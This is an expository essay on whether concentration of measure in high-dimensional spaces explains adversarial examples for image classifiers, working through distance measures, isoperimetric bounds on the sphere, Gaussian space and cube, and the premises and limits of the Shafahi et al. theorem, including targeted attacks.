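# Concentration of measure as an explanation of adversarial examples, and the case of targeted attacks

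## Adversarial examples, class regions and the question at issue

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "ostrich" for pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered copy that looked almost identical to the original but got a wrong label.

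Researchers have since proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of them, so some have asked whether the problem lies in the networks at all. Since 2018, several groups have proved theorems that trace adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. These theorems rely on concentration of measure, the property that nearly every point in such a space lies close to any set that is not too small.

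*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an example in which the network InceptionV3 correctly labels a photograph "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a change that a person cannot see, the network labels the photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The cat picture could have come from an untargeted or a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker searches for a small change that produces any wrong label, so "fire engine" would have worked as well as "guacamole". In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong label in advance and searches for a small change that produces that label.

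Szegedy and colleagues already posed the problem in its targeted form. Given an image x and a label l, they looked for the smallest change r for which x + r is still a valid image and the classifier labels it l. For one set of pictures they chose the label "ostrich", and the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an untargeted attack amounts to running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the closest result. The smallest change that produces any wrong label is therefore never larger than the smallest change that produces a chosen one, and it may be much smaller, because some labels are harder to reach than others. They report separate results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest one and one picked at random. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, a proof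 that some wrong label lies close to a photograph does not establish how far away the other 998 wrong labels are.

### Images as points in a cube

An image can be described geometrically by treating it as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three brightness values (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale from 0 to 1. A 32×32 image therefore consists of 3,072 numbers, and a 224×224 image of 150,528. If the list has n numbers, the image is a point in the cube [0,1]^n, which has one axis for each number. The cube contains every possible image of that size, and the great majority look like television static.

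Changing an image means moving from one point of the cube to another, and the literature measures the length of the move in several ways:

- The Euclidean distance, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The largest single change, or L∞, is the biggest change to any one coordinate.
- The number of changed coordinates, or L0, ignores how much each of them changes. It also goes by the name of Hamming distance.
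- The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared Euclidean distance divided by n. Because it is an average per coordinate, it allows comparisons between images of different sizes.

These measures can give very different results. The table compares two changes to a 224×224 colour image. One shifts every coordinate by one step of the usual 256-level brightness scale, and the other turns one black pixel white.

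| Change | Euclidean distance | Largest single change | Changed coordinates | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate by 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.004 | 150,528 | 0.000015 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1 | 3 | 0.000020 |

The two changes are about equally small in Euclidean distance. The white pixel is 255 times larger than the other change when measured by the largest change to any one coordinate, but about 50,000 times smaller when measured by the number of coordinates changed. A theorem about one distance therefore may not hold for another. Carlini and Wagner add that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

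We can judge what counts as "small" by comparing it with the distance between two random points of the cube. Two numbers picked uniformly between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Over n coordinates the squared distance averages n/6, so the distance is about √(n/6). MathWorld's *Hypercube Line Picking* lists a proven upper bound on the mean distance slightly below this value. The simulated means in Martin Thoma's *Average Distance of Random Points in a Unit Hypercube*, 12.91 for n = 1,000 and 40.82 for n = 10,000, agree with the formula to two decimals. For the two image sizes above, the typical distances are 22.6 and 158.

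Adversarial changes are tiny on this scale. The ostrich pictures of Szegedy and colleagues differed from their originals by a root mean square of 0.0065 per coordinate, averaged over 64 images. On a 224×224 image, that is a Euclidean distance of about 2.5, or 1.6% of the distance between two random points. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked a wide range of newer networks and found a typical MSE of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, with smaller values on harder tasks. Two random points have an MSE of about 1/6 whatever n is, so these attacks move an image by 2.4% to 0.24% of the typical distance.

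### Class regions and class distributions

A classifier assigns a label to every point of the cube, including images that look like static. The class region of a label, such as "tabby cat", is the set of all points that the classifier gives that label. Class regions do not overlap, and together they fill the cube, so their volumes add up to 1. If there are 1,000 labels, at least one class region has a volume of 1/1,000 or less.

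Real photographs of tabby cats come from a class distribution, the probability distribution from which the real examples of a class are drawn. This distribution does not depend on the classifier. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives each class a probability density over the cube and uses a separate number for the fraction of the cube that the classifier labels with that class.

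Natural images may fill almost none of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took 32×32 photographs of vegetable seeds, added many altered copies (flipped, rotated, cropped), and computed the volume of a box just large enough to hold all the images of one class. The average for the 15 classes corresponds to a volume of roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, where the whole cube has volume 1. This is an estimate from a sample, and the true distribution of seed photographs could spread more widely, but it suggests that almost all of the cube a classifier has to label contains no natural images.

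Mathematicians call the size of a set its measure, which here can mean either the share of the cube's volume that the set takes up or the probability that a real example falls into it. A class region can be very large by one of these measures and negligible by the other.

Suppose two classifiers sort photographs into cats and dogs. Classifier A labels an image "dog" only if it is very close to a real dog photograph, and "cat" otherwise. Classifier B labels an image "cat" only if it is very close to a real cat photograph, and "dog" otherwise. As long as no dog photograph is that close to a cat photograph, both classifiers label every photograph correctly, and no test on natural images can tell them apart. Yet the cat region has a volume of nearly 1 under A and nearly 0 under B. High accuracy on natural images therefore hardly constrains the volumes of the class regions, so a theorem about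 "large" classes has to specify the measure.

### Three formal definitions

"A wrong label" is clear enough for the cat and the guacamole. In a proof it needs more care, because the label could be wrong by comparison with several things. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, h for the classifier and c for the function that gives the true label. Then x′, which must lie within the permitted distance of x, is an adversarial example

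- under *prediction change* if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so that the classifier's label has changed, whether or not either label is true;
- under *error region* if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the classifier is wrong about the altered input itself;
- under *corrupted instance* if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so that the classifier's label for the altered input differs from the true label of the original.

The set of all inputs on which the classifier's label differs from the true one is its error region, hence the second name.

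The three definitions coincide when two conditions hold. The first, initial correctness, is that the classifier labels the original correctly, h(x) = c(x), which makes prediction change and corrupted instance equivalent. The second, truth proximity, is that the small change does not alter the true label, c(x′) = c(x), which makes corrupted instance and error region equivalent. The cat picture meets both conditions, since the network labels the original correctly and the altered photograph still shows a cat. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the definitions nearly equivalent in practice when the classifier is highly accurate and the changes are small.

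The three definitions disagree about a perfect classifier. If h and c agree everywhere, the error region is empty and no input can be pushed into it, so by that definition adversarial examples do not exist. But when an input lies close to a boundary between the true classes, a small step across it changes both the true label and the classifier's label, and the other two definitions count that as a successful attack.

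Diochnos and colleagues also work through a toy problem where the gap is large. Each input is a string of bits, all strings are equally likely, and a rule returns "yes" only if every bit on its list is 1. Suppose that the true rule lists 5 bits, and that the classifier has learned those 5 plus 95 needless ones. A random string has about 50 zeros among the classifier's 100 bits, and an attacker must flip all of them to change its "no" to a "yes". To make the classifier wrong, the attacker only has to flip the two or three zeros among the 5 bits that matter, which changes the true answer to "yes" while the classifier still returns "no". The classifier is therefore robust under the prediction-change definition, which requires about 50 flips on average, but fragile under the error-region definition, which requires 2.5.

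Most papers on whether adversarial examples are inevitable require only that the output not change, according to *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). A smaller group, including Diochnos and colleagues, use the error region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues classify the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues under prediction change, but its formal definition compares the new label with the class that the original input x came from, which is the corrupted-instance condition. The difference matters little because the theorem treats inputs that the classifier already misclassifies as a separate case.

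Under the corrupted-instance definition, a targeted attacker who starts from a cat needs only a nearby point in the class region of "guacamole". Under the error-region definition, the true label of that point must also still be "cat", so the classifier must already label some cat in the cube as "guacamole".

### The question and three objections

Does high-dimensional geometry alone guarantee that every classifier has adversarial examples, however it is built and trained? If so, does it guarantee only untargeted ones, or can a small change also produce any label the attacker chooses? If geometry is enough, no training method can remove adversarial examples, and a defence can at best somewhat increase the size of the change an attacker needs. Otherwise, the explanation must draw on something more specific, such as how natural images are distributed or how neural networks compute. *Existence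 of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) adds to the geometric explanation by deriving adversarial examples for networks with random weights from an isoperimetric inequality, a lower bound on how fast a set grows when one adds all the points near it.

In January 2019 Shamir and colleagues raised three objections to explanations by concentration of measure. First, the arguments work only for untargeted attacks, because a point near a boundary is likely to have just one other class on the far side. Second, the arguments must assume that each class has a large measure. Third, the natural examples of a class may be a tiny fraction of its class region, at the centre and far from any boundary, in which case the arguments do not explain why small changes to natural examples cause misclassification.

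## Concentration of measure: why a large set lies close to almost every point

The proofs that drew these objections are mostly geometry and involve classifiers only in the last step. They start from concentration of measure, which is easy to confuse with a simpler fact about high-dimensional balls.

### Thin shells and growing sets

*Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε* (Ismailov, Kanel-Belov and Ivlev, 2023) opens with a puzzle that the mathematician Vladimir Arnold liked to give his students. If a 100-dimensional watermelon is one metre across and has a rind one centimetre thick, how much of it is pulp?

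Scaling the radius of an n-dimensional ball by 1 − t multiplies its volume by (1 − t)^n. A 100-dimensional watermelon with a diameter of one metre and a one-centimetre rind has pulp with a radius of 49 centimetres out of 50, so the pulp's share of the volume is 0.98^100, or 13%. (The paper prints 1 − 1/e, about 63%, which is the rind's share when the radius, not the diameter, is one metre.) A three-dimensional watermelon with the same diameter and rind is 94% pulp. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of coordinates in a 32×32 colour image, the pulp's share is about 10⁻²⁷.

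Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball thus lies in a thin outer shell. This describes only how far points lie from one centre, so it does not guarantee that a large set lies close to almost every point. Suppose a space consists of two balls in 3,072 dimensions, each of radius 1, with their centres 10 units apart. Nearly every point lies close to the surface of its own ball, and each ball makes up half of the space. But expanding one ball by any distance less than 8 units (adding every point of the space within that distance of it) adds nothing, because the other ball starts 8 units away.

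Concentration of measure is a stronger property, and the space of two balls lacks it. It requires that a small expansion of any set of measure one half, however jagged or scattered, covers nearly the whole space. The arguments about adversarial examples depend on this property because a classifier can divide the cube into class regions of any shape, and we cannot tell from a picture's distance to the centre whether it lies near the region of a wrong label.

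### The concentration function

The concentration function measures how well a space has this property. Write μ for the measure, scaled so that the whole space has measure 1, and A_ε for the expansion of a set A by a distance ε. The concentration function is

α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2.

The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set that fills at least half of it. (Strictly, it is a supremum, since a worst-case set need not exist.) If α(0.1) = 0.01, then every set that fills half of the space lies within 0.1 of at least 99% of it. In the space of two balls, α(5) is still 1/2.

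*Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022) credits the definition to Amir and Milman. Milman had earlier proved a theorem about slices of convex bodies using Paul Lévy's estimate of the size of a cap on a sphere. Sequences of spaces where the effect grows with dimension are called Lévy families. *On the geometry of similarity search* defines a Lévy family as a sequence of spaces, one for each n, in which α(ε) tends to 0 for every fixed ε > 0 as n grows. In a normal Lévy family, α(ε) falls at least as fast as C₁ exp(−C₂ε²n), where C₁ and C₂ are constants.

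Concentration also applies to functions. Let f be a function whose value changes by at most the distance its input moves, and let M be its median. The set where f ≤ M has measure at least one half, and f is at most M + ε on the ε-expansion of that set, so f exceeds M + ε on a share of the space no larger than α(ε). The same reasoning bounds the share where f falls below M − ε. In a space with strong concentration, every such function is therefore close to its median at almost every point.

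### On the sphere, caps grow slowest

Mathematicians first worked this out on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Distances here run along the surface, so they are angles in radians, and n is the number of coordinates. A cap is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, such as a half sphere. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, caps have the smallest boundary among all subsets of a given measure (Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek, 2024, *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*).

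When a set expands by a tiny distance δ, it gains a layer of thickness δ along its boundary, and the measure of this layer is about δ times the size of the boundary. A cap has the smallest boundary of any set of its measure, so it gains the least at the start. The expanded set is a larger cap, which again has the smallest boundary for its measure. If another set starts with the same measure and both expand, then whenever their measures are equal, the other set is growing at least as fast as the cap, so its measure never drops below the cap's.

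To bound the expansion of every set of measure one half, it is then enough to calculate the expansion of a half sphere. Shafahi and colleagues use a bound that they take from a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman: the expansion by ε has measure at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

As Aubrun and colleagues quote it, the book's own statement has a slightly weaker exponent, with n − 2 in place of n − 1 in this notation. They also prove the sharper bound 1 − ½ exp(−nε²/2) for n > 2, which implies the version with n − 1.

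Suppose a half sphere expands by 0.1 radians, a little under 6 degrees. On an ordinary globe, it now covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere whose points have 1,000 coordinates, it covers at least 99.5%, and with 3,072 coordinates it misses at most one part in seven million.

Nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, because the slices parallel to the equator shrink quickly with distance from it. On a unit sphere, the slice at an angle θ above the equator has radius cos θ. On a globe, the circle of latitude at θ = 0.1 radians is half a percent shorter than the equator. On the sphere with n coordinates, the slices have n − 2 dimensions, so their size is proportional to (cos θ)^(n−2). For n = 3,072, the slice at θ = 0.1 is about 0.995^3070, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, times the size of the equator. The same argument applies to every choice of pole.

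*Quantum Thermodynamics and Canonical Typicality* (2017) derives this too, and adds that some points may still lie rather far from the half sphere. The opposite pole, for instance, is always 90 degrees from the edge. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the same argument about caps but cautions that real images do not spread uniformly over a sphere.

### In Gaussian space, half-spaces grow slowest

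Images are points in a cube, and Gaussian space is the intermediate step in extending concentration from the sphere to the cube. A random point in Gaussian space has n independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The measure of a set is the probability that such a point falls in it.

Write F for the normal distribution function, so that F(a) is the probability that a single normal variable is at most a, and F⁻¹ for its inverse. In the early 1970s Borell, and independently Sudakov and Tsirelson, proved the isoperimetric theorem that *On some inequalities for Gaussian measures* sets out: a set of measure p, expanded by a Euclidean distance r, has measure at least

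F(F⁻¹(p) + r).

Half-spaces reach this minimum. The half-space of all points whose first coordinate is at most a has measure F(a). Expanding it by r moves its boundary from a to a + r, so its measure becomes F(a + r). The other n − 1 coordinates don't affect either measure, so n does not appear in the formula.

For p = 1/2, F⁻¹(p) = 0, so the guaranteed measure is F(r), or 84% after one unit, 97.7% after two and 99.87% after three. Other shapes exceed this minimum. For example, a ball around the origin that holds half of the measure has a radius of about √n, and in high dimensions the distance of a random point from the origin has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Expanding the ball by one unit therefore raises its measure from 50% to about 92%, compared with 84% for the half-space.

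### From Gaussian space to the cube

Shafahi and colleagues note that the shape that grows slowest on the cube, if there is one, depends on the volume of the set and the distance by which it is expanded. They therefore derive a result for the cube from the Gaussian theorem, using a method adapted from Ledoux's book on concentration of measure.

They apply F to each coordinate separately, which turns a random Gaussian point into a uniformly random point of the cube. If z is a normal variable, F(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, because the probability that F(z) ≤ u is the probability that z ≤ F⁻¹(u), which is u.

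The map also brings points closer together. The slope of F is the normal density, which is never more than 1/√(2π), about 0.4. Two points at a distance r in Gaussian space are therefore at most r/√(2π) apart in the cube.

Now take any set A of volume v in the cube.

1. Let B be the set of all Gaussian points that land in A. Its Gaussian measure is v.
2. Expand B by √(2π)·ε. By the Gaussian theorem, the result has measure at least F(F⁻¹(v) + √(2π)·ε).
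3. Every point of this expansion lands within ε of A, because the map shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π).

The expansion of A by a Euclidean distance ε therefore satisfies

volume of A_ε ≥ F(F⁻¹(v) + √(2π)·ε).

For v = 1/2 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is F(2.507), or 99.4%. So for every n, at least 99.4% of the cube lies within Euclidean distance 1 of any set that fills half of it. Less than one part in three million lies more than 2 away from the set.

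We can compare this guarantee with two specific halves of the cube. One contains the images whose first coordinate is at most 1/2. The other contains the images whose average brightness is at most 1/2, and its boundary cuts the cube diagonally. The figures for the diagonal half use the normal approximation for large n.

| Distance ε | Guaranteed for any half | First coordinate at most 1/2 | Average brightness at most 1/2 |
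|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 60% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 100% | 95.8% |
| 1 | 99.4% | 100% | 99.97% |

At a distance of 0.1, the half defined by one coordinate grows more slowly and almost matches the guarantee. At 0.5, the half defined by brightness grows more slowly. So the guarantee is close to the actual growth of the slower half for small distances but somewhat underestimates it for larger ones.

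A simpler but weaker form of the bound for v = 1/2 is 1 − exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Shafahi and colleagues print 2π instead of π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a misprint and correct.

The shell fact has a counterpart in the cube, which also follows from the expansion of sets. An image's distance from the centre of the cube changes by at most ε when the image moves by ε, so it is a function of the kind described above. For at least 98.8% of the cube, this distance is therefore within one unit of its median, which is about 16 for 32×32 colour images and 112 for 224×224 ones.

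### Why the relative change vanishes

Adding dimensions does not make sets grow faster in Euclidean distance. *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube* (2023) gives a short argument. Extending a set in the d-dimensional cube by one coordinate that may take any value produces a set in the (d + 1)-dimensional cube with the same volume and boundary area. Every slow-growing set therefore has an equally slow-growing counterpart in all higher dimensions.

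The typical distance between two random images is about √(n/6), which grows with n. Getting from a random point into a given half of the cube only requires crossing the boundary by the shortest path. When the boundary is flat, that path runs in a single direction, and a random point of the cube has a standard deviation of √(1/12), or 0.29, in any one direction. The theorem extends this to boundaries of every shape, so the distance to the other side stays at about one unit as n grows.

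| Input | Coordinates n | Typical distance | One unit as a share of it | MSE of a change of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test case | 100 | 4.1 | 24% | 0.01 |
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 22.6 | 4.4% | 0.00033 |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 158 | 0.6% | 0.0000066 |

The last figure is within the range of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured for attacks on real networks. This agreement proves little by itself, because the theorem applies to uniformly random points of the cube, while the attacks started from photographs.

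Cubes with plain Euclidean distance are not a Lévy family. The half defined by the first coordinate covers 60% of the cube after an expansion of 0.1, however large n is, so α(0.1) does not tend to 0. If we divide every distance by √n, cubes do form a normal Lévy family. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the bound α(ε) ≤ exp(−πε²) for the unrescaled cube. An MSE of γ corresponds to ε² = nγ, so the share that an expansion misses is at most exp(−πnγ), which vanishes as n grows for any fixed γ. The sphere of radius 1 needs no rescaling, because two random points on it are always about 90 degrees apart, and the distance needed on the sphere shrinks as 1/√n.

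"Almost every point" allows exceptions. Ismailov and colleagues point out that the distance from a single point to a set of fixed volume can be arbitrarily large. A completely white 224×224 image lies 194 units from the half of the cube with average brightness at most 1/2, more than the typical distance between two random images. The theorem limits only the total volume of the exceptions, so photographs could be among them.

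### Other ways of measuring distance

How strongly the cube concentrates depends on how distance is measured. Shafahi and colleagues extend the bound to the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. For L0, the number of changed coordinates, they use a different proof, based on work by Talagrand. If one may change k coordinates freely, the expansion of a set of volume v covers at least 1 − exp(−k²/n)/v of the cube. The table applies these bounds to a set that fills half of the cube for 224×224 colour images.

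| Distance | Enough to reach 99% from any half | Typical distance between two random images |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (L2) | 0.93 | 158 |
| Sum of absolute changes (L1) | 360 | 50,176 |
| Number of changed coordinates (L0) | 894 | 150,528 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | at least 0.49 for some halves | nearly 1 |

For the first three distances, less than 1% of the typical distance is enough. The distance given by the largest single change behaves differently. If an attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.03, the half of the cube where the first coordinate is at most 1/2 grows from 50% to 53% of the cube, whether the image has 3 coordinates or 150,528. Changing the other coordinates doesn't help, because only the first determines which half an image is in.

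The Euclidean bound still holds for L∞, since the largest change to any one coordinate is never more than the Euclidean distance, but it is weak for changes that small. Shafahi and colleagues note that no method could improve it much, because some sets grow almost as slowly as the bound allows. High dimension alone therefore does not make every half of the cube close to almost every point in L∞, which they describe as commonly used in work on adversarial examples.

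### Small sets

A set of volume less than one half also comes close to almost every point, but it has to be expanded further. In the formula for the cube, F⁻¹(v) is negative when v is below 1/2, so the set must first expand by |F⁻¹(v)|/√(2π) to cover half of the cube. Expanding it by one more unit then brings the coverage to 99.4%, as before.

| Volume of the set | Distance to reach half the cube | Distance to reach 99.4% | Share of typical distance, 32×32 | Share of typical distance, 224×224 |
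|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| 1/10 | 0.51 | 1.51 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.23 | 2.23 | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.90 | 2.90 | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.39 | 3.39 | 15.0% | 2.1% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8.49 | 9.49 | 42% | 6.0% |

Shrinking the set from a thousandth of the cube's volume to a millionth adds 0.66 units to the distance, and shrinking it to a billionth adds another 0.50. The distance grows this slowly because the tails of the normal distribution are thin, so a modest step outwards reduces the remaining probability by a large factor. The appendix of Shafahi and colleagues gives an upper limit of √(ln(1/(2v))/π) for the extra distance. This limit does not depend on n, so for a fixed volume v the extra distance becomes negligible relative to √n as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rely on this for targeted attacks, where the region of the target class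 may be small.

The head start exists in any space with a concentration function, not only the cube. Suppose that A has measure greater than α(ε₀), but that its expansion by ε₀ covers less than half of the space. Then the points outside the expansion form a set C of measure more than one half, so expanding C by ε₀ must cover all but a share α(ε₀) of the space. But no point of A lies within ε₀ of C, so the expansion of C misses all of A, whose measure is greater than α(ε₀). This is a contradiction, so the expansion of A must cover at least half of the space. On the sphere with 3,072 coordinates, a set of measure 1/1,000 reaches one half after expanding by about 0.064 radians, or 3.6 degrees.

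Ismailov and colleagues show that two sets of volume v each in the cube are never more than about twice the head start apart, which is 2.5 units for v = 1/1,000. For large n, some pairs are at least 72% of that distance apart, so the true maximum is not far below this bound. The bound depends partly on the shape of the space. In a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, the greatest distance between two sets of volume v grows like ln(1/v), faster than the square root of ln(1/v) that holds for cubes and balls, but it still does not grow with n.

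This argument assumes that the set's volume v stays fixed, or at least does not fall too quickly, as n grows. For example, the images in which every coordinate is at most 1/2 form a smaller cube of volume 2⁻ⁿ. In a random image, about half of the coordinates are above 1/2, by 1/4 on average, and lowering them all to 1/2 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about √(n/24). This is half the typical distance between two random images, whatever the dimension. When a set's volume falls exponentially with n, the distance from a typical image to the set can also grow as √n, so the relative change need not vanish.

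The bound can be uninformative for sets of extremely small volume. The box around the 32×32 seed photographs of one class had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. For a set that small, the formula guarantees only that an expansion of 28 units covers half of the cube, while two random 32×32 images are just 22.6 units apart.

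## The argument from how a classifier divides the space

We can apply the bounds on growing sets to a classifier by expanding the set of points it does not label "cat". If this set fills at least half of the cube, nearly every point of the cube lies close to it, including nearly every point of the cat region unless that region is very small. Shafahi and colleagues built their theorem on this step. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) had used a similar step earlier that year in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, but they measured a set by the probability that an image falls in it instead of by its volume.

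### Three premises and a proof

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues deals with one class c at a time and has three premises:

- The classifier gives every point of the cube exactly one label.
- The class region of c fills at most half of the cube's volume.
- The class distribution of c has a density that never exceeds some finite number U. The uniform distribution over the cube has density 1, so U = 10 means that no part of the cube is more than ten times as likely as under the uniform distribution.

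The theorem holds for class regions of any shape and for any training method. Its volume premise excludes a class whose region fills more than half of the cube, and at most one class can have such a region. In the example of cats and dogs, classifier A's cat region fills nearly the whole cube, so the theorem covers the dogs but not the cats.

The proof has four steps.

1. Take all points with a label other than c. They fill at least half of the cube.
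2. Expand this set by a Euclidean distance ε. By the bound for the cube, the expansion misses at most 1 − F(√(2π)·ε) of the volume, where F is the normal distribution function. This is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
3. The missed points are the safe ones: the classifier labels them c, and it also labels every point within ε of them c.
4. A random image of class c falls into a set of volume v with a probability of at most U·v, so it is safe with a probability of at most U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

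With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random image of class c therefore either has a wrong label already or lies within ε of a point with a wrong label.

The misprint of 2π for π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected, comes from the appendix, where a bound on the tail of the normal distribution lacks a factor of 1/2 in its exponent. The printed version is false. Suppose class c is uniform over the cube and the classifier gives the label c to every image with average brightness above 1/2. For ε = 2 and large n, about 2.1 × 10⁻¹² of the cube is safe, but the maximum under the printed formula is 9.7 × 10⁻¹³.

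The same proof works on the unit sphere. If V is the highest ratio of a class's density to the uniform density, a random image from that class is mislabelled or within ε radians of a wrong label with probability at least 1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2). For n = 3,072 coordinates, V = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this probability is at least 99.98%.

### How the guarantee depends on U

For U = 1, the formula for the cube gives 99.3% at a distance of 1. But U = 1 requires the images of the class to be spread evenly over the whole cube. The class region fills at most half of the cube, so the classifier would mislabel at least half of those images even without an attack. In general, the classifier labels at most a fraction U·f of the class correctly, where f is the volume of the class region. High accuracy on the class therefore requires U to be about 2 or more, and about 1,000 or more if the region has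 a volume of 1/1,000.

The table gives the distance at which the formula guarantees 99%, both in absolute terms and as a share of the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

| U | Distance for 99% | Share of typical distance, 32×32 | Share of typical distance, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.71 | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.24 | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 8.57 | 38% | 5.4% |
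| 2ⁿ | 26 (32×32) or 182 (224×224) | 115% | 115% |

The distance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of U, so even U = 1,000,000 barely weakens the guarantee. An exponentially large U weakens it much more. In the last row, the class is spread evenly over the smaller cube where every coordinate is at most 1/2. That cube has volume 2⁻ⁿ, so U = 2ⁿ, and the formula requires a change larger than the distance between two random images, whatever the dimension.

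The condition is much stricter for changes as small as those of real attacks. An MSE of 10⁻⁴ on a 224×224 colour image is a distance of 3.88, and at that distance the formula gives a positive probability only if U is below about 8 × 10²¹. A class spread evenly over images whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 0.999 is already far above this limit, with a U of about 10⁶⁵.

A class can still be vulnerable when the formula is empty, as this example shows. Multiplying every coordinate by 0.999 turns a uniformly random point of the cube into a random image of this class, and moves it by only about 0.22. The original point lies within 1 of a wrong label with probability at least 99.4%, so the image lies within about 1.22 of one with roughly the same probability. A class therefore needs a large U to escape the theorem, but a large U does not guarantee that it is robust. Whether real image classes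 have a small U is an empirical question, and the tiny box around the seed photographs suggests that they do not.

Shafahi and colleagues also give a sharper formula for small class regions. It replaces the tail of the normal distribution beyond √(2π)·ε with the tail beyond F⁻¹(1 − f) + √(2π)·ε. Suppose a class spreads evenly over a region of volume 1/1,000, so that U = 1,000. The simple formula guarantees 99% at a distance of 1.71, and the sharper one does so at 0.47. A smaller region makes the attack easier because the points with other labels fill 99.9% of the cube instead of half.

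Another theorem, which does not use U, guarantees an adversarial example for at least one image of the class, as long as the set of possible images of the class has a volume of at least ½·exp(−πε²). For ε = 10, the size of the Euclidean change in the paper's example pictures, a volume of about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷ is enough. According to the paper, the theorem may apply only at distances that nobody would call small.

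### Small changes to every pixel, and changes to few pixels

Many attacks limit the largest change to any one coordinate. The theorem also holds for this distance, but its simple formula tells us nothing useful about small changes. At ε = 0.03, the formula subtracts 5.3·U from 1. For U = 1,000, it gives a positive probability only above ε = 1.24, but no coordinate in the cube can change by more than 1.

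By the sharper formula, if a class spreads evenly over a region that fills half of the cube, at least 6% of its images are within 0.03 of another label. No proof could raise this figure for every classifier, because splitting the cube in half along its first coordinate gives exactly 6%. If the class spreads evenly over a region of volume 1/1,000, the guarantee rises to 23%. Shafahi and colleagues consider regions this small realistic for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. But the guarantee disappears if the class spreads evenly over less than 77% of its region, and natural images probably fill far less.

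According to the paper, the guarantees for this distance are much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. Much of the difference comes from scale. On a sphere of radius 1 with 3,072 coordinates, a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.018, so a permitted change of 0.1 is more than five times that size.

For attacks that change only k coordinates, but by any amount, the probability is at least

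1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n).

Here k must be of the order of √n. For U = 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires k = 194 of the 3,072 coordinates (6.3%) in a 32×32 image, and k = 1,356 of the 150,528 coordinates (0.9%) in a 224×224 image.

No theorem about all classifiers can improve on the order of √n. For example, a classifier might only check whether more than half of the coordinates are above 1/2. In a random image, the number of such coordinates differs from n/2 by about √n/2, which is 194 for a 224×224 image, and an attacker has to change about that many coordinates to change the classification.

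Shafahi and colleagues mention attacks that succeed by changing a single pixel, or three coordinates. Even for U = 2, their formula gives no useful bound for changes to fewer than 457 coordinates of a 224×224 image. The success of one-pixel attacks must therefore have some other cause, such as the particular way trained networks divide the cube.

### Classifiers that may answer "don't know"

The proof fails if the classifier does not have to label every point. It could label only images close to natural ones and answer "don't know" everywhere else, so that the labeled regions together fill almost none of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues concede that such a classifier might escape adversarial examples, but reply that an attacker could still easily degrade its performance by pushing images into the "don't know" region. If "don't know" is counted as one more label, the proof shows that most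 images lie close to one that the classifier mislabels or refuses to label.

The strength of this reply depends on how much harm a refusal does. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) argues that in many safety-critical applications, abstaining on an adversarial example is less harmful than giving a wrong label. (Feizi also co-authored the theorem.) In such applications, a proof that an attacker can force refusals is much weaker than a proof that they can force errors.

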